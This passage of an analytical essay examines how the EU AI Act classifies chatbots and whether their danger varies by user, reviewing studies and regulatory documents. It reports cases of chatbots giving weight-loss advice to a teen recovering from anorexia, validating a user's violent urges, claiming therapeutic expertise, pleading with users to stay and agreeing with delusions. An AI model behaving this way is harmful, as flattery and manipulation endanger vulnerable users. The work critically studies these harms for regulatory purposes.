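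The choice of test matters mainly when risk varies between users, because the average test and the worst-off test would always agree if everyone faced the same risk. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability under several interpretations, because no single one suits every case. The same approach makes sense for groups, since a regulator that sees the average, the total and the rate in the worst-off group can at least tell when the tier depends on which measure it uses.

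### Tiers as triggers for procedures

A lawyer might object that the argument misunderstands what tiers are for. A high-risk label requires the provider to manage risks, keep records and monitor the product. It doesn't predict what will happen to any particular user, so it can't be false for that user.

This objection defeats the first premise if "track risk" means measuring the danger to each person. It also makes over-classification much less of a problem, since a careful procedure is neither insulting nor dangerous to people who didn't need it. But the first premise holds on a more modest reading, because legislators require the procedures for some systems and not others based on risk, as the preamble and Article 7 make clear. A system in too low a tier does not go through a procedure that its danger to some users would justify, including the check on vulnerable groups that might have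 revealed the mistake.

### Bright lines and their errors

Every general rule gets some cases wrong, and lawyers have long debated how much error to accept for the sake of clarity. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) gives the example of an American rule that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial airliners. The rule was easy to understand, but it grounded many safe pilots and may have let some dangerous younger ones keep flying.

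Diver considers two alternatives. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk of an accident" is closer to what the regulator wants, but people will keep arguing about what it means. Tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use. Exceptions for unusually fit sixty-year-olds raise the same problem, because the regulator then has to define "unusually fit". Diver recommends choosing the wording with the greatest net benefit, after accounting for compliance, mistakes, and the costs of making and applying the rule.

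Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of rules in advance, so rules usually take more work to write. Standards, such as "drive reasonably", leave more for judges to settle afterwards, so they take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires before they act.

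These are good reasons for the AI Act to use lists. Many providers have to classify their own systems, often without much legal help, and it is easier to tell whether a system scores exams than whether it is unreasonably dangerous to anybody. Still, Diver expects regulators to prefer flexible or intricate rules when misclassification has very serious consequences, and 40 serious harms a year in a group of 20,000 seem to meet that description. The age limit for pilots is also based on a fact about the pilot, however crude. A chatbot's intended purpose is a much poorer proxy for this kind of danger, and the resulting errors repeatedly affect the same people.

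Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can distinguish several cases and still be clear in advance. For example, "companion chatbots open to under-18s" is as bright a line as "companion chatbots". The case for bright lines is therefore a weaker argument for basing those lines on purpose.

This defence, however strong, is compatible with every premise of the argument. Its supporters can accept that a single tier is wrong for some users and still hold that clarity and low administrative costs make up for the error.

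### Protection from other laws

Consumer, product safety and platform laws may protect some of the users whom the AI Act's lower tier misses. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider how far existing EU law already prevents or substantially reduces a risk before it adds a use to the high-risk list. On this reasoning, a tier should reflect only the risk that other laws leave in place.

Only this objection could defeat the third premise for a particular system. In the example, other laws would have to cut the vulnerable users' risk by a factor of 20, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000. Nobody in the table would then be above the threshold, and the lower tier would be right for both groups. If those laws only halved the risk, the vulnerable users would still face ten times the threshold and suffer about 20 serious harms a year, so the lower tier would still be wrong for them, though less harmful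 than before. Laws that compensate victims afterwards help even less, unless the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. Article 7 also excludes claims for damages from the forms of redress the Commission considers.

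## How far the danger of an AI system varies with its user

A direct test of the third premise would give the same chatbot reply to different groups of people, measure the extra harm in each group, and check whether it was above a tier's threshold for some groups and below it for others. But it would be unethical, for example, to give diet plans to people recovering from anorexia to see who relapses. Researchers have instead either kept the reply the same and used imagined users, or followed real users, whose conversations all differed.

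### The same reply judged for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used imagined users in their study, *Safe for Whom?* They collected Reddit posts in which people asked for advice on health or money, used a language model to turn the posts into general questions, and kept 48 of the questions. One was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025, answered the questions without knowing anything about the person asking.

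People with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards in the answer. It rated each answer without a profile and again with each client's profile. The answer stayed the same, so this comes close to the comparison in the definition of user-dependent harm, but the result is the model's rating of the danger and not a measurement of the harm itself.

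| Average safety score across the three models | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the typical answer's rating dropped from "safe" (5) to "somewhat unsafe" (3) when the rating took the client's profile into account. For clients with few problems, the rating without a profile was, if anything, too cautious.

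One profile, very similar to the meal-plan example, is of a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia and asks the question about losing weight. The answer recommends eating fewer calories than she burns, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist every fortnight. It suggests only at the end that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional. The judge considered this answer safe for people in general but gave it 2 or 3 for her.

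The financial case is less convincing. A single father who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. The first step in the answer is to put all of it in a savings account while he thinks, where it would earn about 4%, though his debt costs him more than 20%. But the next step is to pay off high-interest debt, so he is harmed only if he stops after the first step or finds the rest too complicated.

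Real users often mention their circumstances. To test whether this solves the problem, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable clients fell from about 1.8 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from about 2.2 to 1.3–1.4 in health. Using the facts that professionals thought most relevant made no significant difference compared with using those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, which suggests that the remaining gap isn't due to users leaving out important facts.

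The authors acknowledge that they did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, that the clients are invented and unrepresentative, and that each test consists of one question and one reply. Such short tests can miss danger that builds up slowly. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbots and mental health, clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. But a longer conversation also gives the chatbot more chances to detect that something is wrong.

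The judge's instructions are a more serious problem. They allowed it to lower an answer's score by one point for a highly vulnerable user and raise it by one point for a user with low vulnerability. If the judge always did so, this adjustment would explain about half of the two-point drop, leaving 0.8 to 1.2 points. The difference between low and high vulnerability would shrink from about 2.5 points to about half a point. The adjustment could also account for the entire gap that remained in finance after five facts. Because it was optional, its real effect is unknown, but the headline figure is probably too large.

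The questions also make a large difference more likely, because the researchers prompted the model that wrote them to pick problems where the safest answer depends heavily on the person. The results are therefore good evidence that such questions exist and that a test without profiles misses the danger, but poor evidence of how much the danger of an ordinary chatbot reply varies. Comparing the results with a tier's threshold would also require a probability of harm, and a score of 3 out of 7 cannot be converted into one.

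### Safety tests for particular users

Other researchers have started building user-specific safety tests, mostly because standard ones ignore the user. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on chatbots that recommend things such as films, criticizes existing methods for blocking the same content for everyone. A horror film may suit one viewer but distress another because of age or past trauma. *PSG-Agent* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the attached user profile, with cases in eight areas including medicine, finance and education. The benchmark's designers chose those differences, so a high score shows that a system detects them but isn't independent evidence that they are large.

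Several newer tests each cover a single group. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluates chatbots on adolescents' mental health conversations, and cites other benchmarks that psychologists designed for suicide and eating disorders. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares several companion platforms at different stages of a crisis. These tests help find dangerous replies, but to show that teenagers are in more danger than adults, researchers would also have to estimate what the same replies do to adults.

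A test can also reveal that protections for a particular group don't work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, whose features included warnings to parents about dangerous chats. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. That rating is a judgement about safeguards, and the test did not measure how many teenagers were harmed.

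### Trials with real users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

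On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so these changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the time of year. People who chatted for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month might both chat more and grow lonelier.

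The subgroup findings have the same weakness. People who tend to become strongly attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. The coefficients were small, 0.11 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and 0.12 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. To show that ChatGPT affects attachment-prone people differently, they would have needed to know how such people fare in a month without it, since they may get lonelier in any month.

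Random assignment does allow a fair comparison between versions of the chatbot. Personal conversations reduced dependence among people who started out more dependent, but they also reduced socializing among people who already socialized little. The same design choice seems to have helped one vulnerable group and hurt another. This finding needs some caution because the researchers first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so that starting measure may be partly an effect of the chatbot, which is the situation VanderWeele warns about.

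In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group lost access for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The participants also saw more people face to face. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or general wellbeing.

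When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer than among newer users (p = 0.021). Hours of daily use made no difference. This is effect modification, since both groups have a comparison, although early adopters may differ from newcomers in other ways. No law lists account age as a vulnerability, yet a provider can look it up in seconds, which is not true of grief or a history of anorexia.

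Two features of the trial may hide larger differences. Participants had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, and the people who depended on it most were probably the least willing to sign up. Also, 84% of participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, so the results may not apply to people who use it for companionship.

There is some evidence that chatbots benefit those people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. The sessions helped more than they had expected. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide. These findings are compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, because a conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness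 in the evening and still replace a phone call to a friend.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone. In that trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

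However, a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare vulnerabilities. If 2% of users were highly vulnerable, only about two such people would get the chatbot, and both could be seriously harmed without noticeably changing the average. Small or null average effects are reassuring for most users, but they don't settle whether the third premise is true.

### Conversation logs and health records

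Rare harms are easier to find in large collections of data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to rate each conversation for the user's vulnerability and for "disempowerment potential", the potential to lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. About 1 in 300 conversations contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%).

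Disempowerment potential rose with user vulnerability. This alone doesn't establish user-dependent harm, because Claude may have replied differently to vulnerable people. But among conversations that already had moderate or severe potential, more vulnerable users also showed more signs of having actually been affected, such as regretting a message Claude had written or acting on a conspiracy theory it had endorsed. This second comparison is between people who had roughly similar conversations, so it comes closer to holding the system's behaviour fixed.

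Sharma and colleagues present the relationship between vulnerability and harm as a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. The same model rated both from the same transcript, and people in crisis may simply reveal more about both. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels. Users also gave more positive feedback than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a provider that relied on satisfaction ratings would miss the problem or even make it worse.

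Some of the data support sorting by use. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Knowing a conversation's topic would therefore help a regulator a good deal, even without any information about the user. But all these conversations take place in one general-purpose product, which makes sorting by use difficult under the AI Act.

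Health records have the advantage that a doctor has examined the person. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis appeared to have worsened through chatbot use. For comparison, they found 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for harmless things such as looking up recipes.

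Of the 28, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 in the harmless group. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis makes people particularly vulnerable. If so, a diagnosis on file would be a poor way to identify those at risk, since many people in a first episode wouldn't have one yet. However, 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. The groups did not differ significantly in past hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts.

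A serious weakness of the study is that it counts a case only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. Clinicians may well ask more questions when somebody becomes psychotic for the first time. The 215,712 patients also include people who never used a chatbot and others whose use nobody recorded, so the 0.013% figure is not the risk to a chatbot user.

The direction of cause is also hard to establish. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new ones in only 3. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a chatbot that supported a man's delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off the episode. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis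 or make it worse. That seems right for the research as a whole, but the lack of a trial seems a poor reason to treat a chatbot's agreement with a manic patient as harmless.

### Using chatbots more and being harmed more

Vulnerable people might suffer more harm from chatbots only because they use them more, which would not make the harm user-dependent. The distinction affects the remedy, because a limit on session length would help if heavy use caused the harm but would do little for the girl recovering from anorexia, whom a single reply was enough to harm.

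Much of the literature does not separate the effects of chatbot use from symptoms that users already had. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that compulsive or dependent use correlates with mental health symptoms. Symptoms could lead to heavy use, heavy use could cause symptoms, or something else, such as losing a job, could cause both. It is also uncertain how many people use chatbots for their mental health. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States suggest that between a quarter and half of respondents do, but there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients.

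The trials gave conflicting results on whether hours of use matter. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, participants chose their own hours, and heavy users did worse. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which removed access at random, heavy and light users benefited equally from stopping. The second trial is better designed to answer this question, but it relied on participants' own estimates of their hours and excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

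Company averages also leave open how much the danger varies between users. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2% of them chat for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about typical teenagers, but a regulator would want to know about the few who chat for hours, and the figures don't show whether they are lonely, ill or doing a lot of homework.

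### Company figures on users in distress

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed three kinds of distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

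| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding up the numbers could count some people more than once. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates of this kind, and Bergson and colleagues were still citing these a year later.

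The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, though they are often read that way. Some people in any population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and the estimates include no comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots. If a chatbot became known for talking people out of suicide, more suicidal people would use it, and their share of users would rise even though the chatbot was preventing deaths. Unlike psychosis or suicidal thoughts, emotional attachment to ChatGPT can't exist without ChatGPT, but the figure for it doesn't show whether the attachment harms those users.

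The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 100 of every million users are in real danger, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,100 people, about 1,000 of whom were not in danger. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's, but the similarity means little because they counted patients whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to have made worse, whereas OpenAI counted users with symptoms from any cause.

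OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's replies are more relevant to the danger. OpenAI estimated that after an update to GPT-5, replies that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in sensitive conversations. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But if the improvement was even half that large, the danger to vulnerable users fell substantially within a few months, while ChatGPT's intended purpose stayed the same.

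The prevalence figures do help with one part of the argument about tiers, the size of the vulnerable group. In the invented example of a chatbot with one million users, 2% were vulnerable. If only 0.15% were, their yearly risk would have to reach about 600 times the threshold, instead of 45 times, before the average moved the chatbot into the higher tier. An average would therefore be almost useless for detecting danger to a group of this size. A weekly share understates the group somewhat, because different people are in crisis in different weeks.

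Neither OpenAI's figures nor the trials measure how much extra risk a chatbot adds for somebody who is suicidal or becoming psychotic, and for some of these people a chatbot could lower the risk. A critic of the AI Act can therefore argue with some confidence that the danger of a chatbot varies between users, but can't yet prove that it varies enough to cross a tier's threshold.

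## How the EU AI Act classifies companion and self-help chatbots

An example can show whether the AI Act would treat a chatbot differently depending on who uses it, even without a precise measure of the danger. Suppose a company sells a text-based companion chatbot called Wren. It remembers what people tell it and messages them if they stay away for a day. It agrees with most of what they say, and when they try to leave, it asks them to stay a little longer. The company advertises it as entertainment and "a friend to unwind with", for anyone aged 13 or over.

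Three people use Wren every evening: a healthy adult, a 14-year-old, and a man in his first episode of psychosis who believes his neighbours are spying on him.

| Legal route | Fact that decides the outcome | Healthy adult | 14-year-old | Man with psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | Whether the provider claims a medical purpose | Not a device | Same | Same |
| Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Whether a manipulative technique distorts behaviour and causes significant harm | Breach unlikely | Breach more plausible | Breach more plausible |
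| Article 5(1)(b), vulnerability | Whether Wren exploits a listed vulnerability and causes significant harm | Does not apply | Possible, because of age | Possible, if his psychosis counts as a disability |
| Annex III | Whether the purpose matches a listed use | No match | Same | Same |
| Article 50 | Whether Wren talks directly to people | Notice that it is a machine | Notice that suits the age group | Perhaps repeated reminders |

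Unless a regulator finds a breach of Article 5, Wren's provider has little more than transparency duties, whichever of the three is using it.

### Medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends, for example, to diagnose, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. Official guidance counts software meant to "assess, monitor, and manage depression" as covered, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the AI Act from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The regulation's preamble excludes products for lifestyle and wellbeing. Wren's provider promises company and relaxation, so Wren is not a medical device.

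Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on the provider's claims, including its advertising. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the Act's lists, states that a chatbot is likely to be a medical device if it is marketed as addressing specific mental health conditions or guiding users through therapy. A medical purpose counts even if the product also has other purposes, so an advert promising that Wren relieves social anxiety disorder could change its classification.

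Apps on both sides of the boundary can look alike. Patients can use a depression app alone at home, and like a wellbeing app, it may consist of mood questionnaires, exercises and videos.

None of the three users affects the outcome, because it depends on the purpose the provider intends for Wren. The man with psychosis may be using Wren to cope with his illness, but the provider did not intend it for that. If the provider sold Wren as a treatment for psychosis, it would be a medical device even when a healthy adult used it.

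Even as a medical device, Wren would be high-risk only if its class under device law required an outside assessment, as the European Commission explains in its draft guidelines.

The same chatbot inside a teddy bear might be classified differently, because toy safety law is also on the Annex I list. The draft guidelines include harm to mental health among the dangers a component's failure could cause, such as psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. A talking toy could therefore be high-risk if it might traumatise a child and toy law required an outside assessment. A phone app for teenagers is unlikely to count as a toy.

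### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Who the user is matters most under Article 5. Both bans cover a system that materially distorts someone's behaviour, even if the provider did not intend this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices add that providers must not sell systems reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. SciencesPo's law clinic, DIGILAW Clinique, and the European consumer organisation BEUC argue that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind. Wren's pleas to stay might qualify, since they exist to prolong conversations. But a regulator would also have to show that the pleas caused significant harm or were reasonably likely to. That is difficult if a healthy adult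 goes to bed twenty minutes late, but easier if the man with psychosis stays up until four in the morning while Wren agrees with him about the neighbours.

Article 5(1)(b) lists age as a vulnerability, which covers the 14-year-old. Psychosis may count as a disability, but the Act's definition covers long-term impairments, and a first episode might not be one yet. This could exclude many of the people in danger, since most patients in the Vanderbilt study were in their first episode. Companion apps appeal especially to lonely and grieving people, but SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think the ban doesn't cover loneliness or grief.

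The word "exploit" is another obstacle, as it was for the meal plan. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of mentally disabled people's limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. Wren's behaviour is less specific, since it agrees with the man about his neighbours just as it agrees with the healthy adult about films.

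Article 5 also has no requirements short of a ban. If Wren breaches it because of its effect on 14-year-olds, the provider cannot sell that version to anyone, and must either change how Wren behaves or find a way to keep teenagers out. If Wren doesn't breach it, Article 5 doesn't require the provider to do anything for teenagers.

### Annex III and emotion recognition

Annex III does not list companionship as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), language-based companions are not specifically high-risk. They can become high-risk if the provider intends them to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face on a video call.

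If the 14-year-old types "I feel awful", Wren can respond to the sadness without being classified as high-risk, because the meaning of a typed sentence is not biometric data. Wren becomes high-risk if the provider adds voice calls and software that detects sadness in a trembling voice. The draft guidelines also treat a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the results. Software that detects pain or tiredness is exempt because those are physical states.

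The Commission is concerned that emotion recognition is intrusive, and that it is unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. These are reasonable grounds for regulating it, but they have little to do with why Wren might hurt a man with psychosis, since a text-only version could reinforce his delusion just as well.

The rules on biometric data would also complicate attempts to identify vulnerable users. Under the draft guidelines, software that estimates age from a face is not high-risk, because age isn't a sensitive attribute in EU data protection law. Health is a sensitive attribute, so if Wren analysed voices for signs of psychosis and sorted users accordingly, it would probably become high-risk as a biometric categorisation system. The provider could look for the same signs in users' typed messages and stay in the lower tier.

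### Disclosure and the underlying model

Article 50 applies because Wren talks directly to people. Wren's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If the provider intends the system to interact with people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, it must take their characteristics into account. Wren's minimum age is 13, so this rule covers the 14-year-old.

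According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, a provider can comply by showing a notice at the start of each conversation. But this may not be enough for users who are in distress or at risk of becoming attached, and they may need continued reminders. The provider's obligations can therefore depend on the user, even though the risk tier stays the same.

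The reminders may not help much. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites growing evidence that AI labels can deepen trust in a system, and a study in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after being explicitly told it was a chatbot. A reminder also would not address the delusion of the man with psychosis, who may know that Wren is software and still treat its agreement as independent confirmation that the neighbours are spying.

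The company that supplies Wren's underlying model may have its own duties. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks that may include harm to public mental health. They must also report serious harm to a person's mental health if the model caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. These duties would not apply if Wren ran on a model that was not classified as having systemic risk.

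### The Commission's first review of the lists

The Commission must consider every year whether to amend Annex III and the list of banned practices. During the first review, which it published on 20 May 2026, one member state asked whether self-help chatbots outside medical device law should be classified as high-risk. Their providers present them as wellbeing tools, but they can affect users' decisions about mental health. Companion and mental support chatbots also came up repeatedly in a public consultation in summer 2025 that drew 547 responses.

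The European Commission replied that medical device law already covers some of these chatbots and that the Article 5 bans potentially cover the most harmful ones. Most of the others don't fit any use listed in Annex III, though some with emotion recognition do. The Commission added that disclosure may reduce some of the risk, and that platform and data protection law provide further safeguards. It decided to see how these rules work in practice and to monitor the chatbots closely before considering an amendment.

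There are good reasons for this caution. When the Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025, the bans had applied for only a few months and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Many member states saw no need for changes yet. The Commission can add a use only within Annex III's existing areas, and only with evidence of a comparable risk, not just public concern. That evidence is still incomplete.

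In May 2025 Italy's data protection regulator imposed a €5 million fine on Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, partly because the company did too little to verify users' ages.

One part of the reply is circular, however. Most self-help chatbots aren't on the list, which is why the member state asked whether to extend it. The Commission gave a fuller answer about software for independent learning, for which it found limited evidence of a high risk and no incidents. It concluded that in most cases this software posed a lower risk than the listed systems, but it reached no such conclusion about self-help chatbots.

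Waiting for evidence also works only if someone collects it. Wren is not high-risk, so its provider has no duty to monitor it after sale. The Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities before its next review, due in 2026. Those authorities will struggle to see what happens in private conversations unless companies or users tell them.

### Significant harm and harm that builds up

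SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC agree that the "significant harm" required by Article 5 can be psychological, but they object to the threshold. Judging by the Commission's examples, they think a companion chatbot meets it only when it creates dependence or addiction that could lead to self-harm or harm to others, and that manipulation causing milder harm would be acceptable. They want psychological harm to count even without a link to physical injury or material damage.

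A person can suffer badly without a physical injury. But a breach of Article 5 takes a product off the market, and without Article 5's harm threshold, the ban might cover every app that sends a wistful message to a user who has stopped logging in. A lower threshold makes more sense for a duty to test and monitor a product, which is roughly what the high-risk tier requires.

Krook is more concerned that a chatbot could worsen someone's low mood over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the AI Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. Such harm would be hard to prove. An investigator who read any one evening's conversation between the man and Wren might find nothing worse than an agreeable chatbot, and after six months would still have to separate Wren's influence from the normal course of the illness.

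A single reply can cause some harms. Krook mentions a real user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice from a chatbot, a case much like the meal-plan example. In such a case, the causal link would be easier to trace, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot manipulated or exploited the user.

### Tests of Replika, Character.AI and My AI

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC invented three users to see how real companion chatbots treat vulnerable people. Each user talked to one chatbot in sessions of about half an hour over six weeks in December and January. Mark wanted something like a girlfriend and used Replika. Maya asked a "therapist" character on Character.AI about her mental health and a violent relationship. Anna, a minor, used My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot.

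Replika had some strong safeguards. It refused sexual conversations about minors and sent helpline numbers when Mark confirmed that he was suicidal. But it also started flirting while still in its "friend" mode, awarded more points for longer messages, and promoted its paid version at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement. When Mark said during a romantic conversation that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings.

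The therapist character on Character.AI implied it had professional expertise and assured Maya that it would keep her secrets. It recognised that she was describing abuse, but when she mentioned a child in the home, it did not suggest child protection services or ask about immediate danger. Throughout the conversation, the provider displayed a small notice below the text box saying that the character was an AI, but the character's messages suggested otherwise.

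My AI was the most careful. It refused to flirt with Anna and referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes ended distressing conversations abruptly. Its age check was weaker than Replika's, which blocked the email address of users who gave an age below the limit. My AI and Character.AI also rejected these users, but then let them register with the same address and a higher age.

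These tests can't show that My AI is safer than the others, because each invented user tried only one chatbot. My AI may have been careful because Anna was a minor, and it might have treated Mark differently. The testers also didn't include a user without vulnerabilities, which would have shown whether the chatbots adapt to the person at all. They improvised their conversations, so the results show that certain failures happen but not how often.

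The results suggest that companions differ considerably in design, which an entry based on purpose alone would not reflect. SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC propose stricter duties for more immersive companions such as Replika. This would sort products by features that a regulator can inspect, but the same feature may be harmless to Mark and dangerous to someone else.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

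The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, instead places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this group (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). By January 2027 OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing systemic risks, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental wellbeing.

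This goes further than Article 50, because OpenAI will have to examine how its service affects people as well as tell them that it is a machine. Independent auditors will check its compliance, and approved researchers will be able to request data. Their work could provide some of the evidence that the Commission wants before it amends Annex III.

It is unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversations. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users, but these are users of ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Many chats involve no web search. The law also requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, the assessment could largely miss conversations about suicide or delusions.

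A threshold based on reach also leaves out smaller companion chatbots, however dangerous they are to each user. SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC cite worldwide figures of about 40 million total users for Replika and 20 million monthly users for Character.AI, so neither could reach 45 million users in the EU. Snapchat has about 95 million EU users and is already a designated platform. Of the three companies in the tests, the heaviest duties therefore apply only to the one whose chatbot was most careful. A service can also lose its designation if its user numbers fall. The Commission ended the designation of the video site Stripchat in May 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

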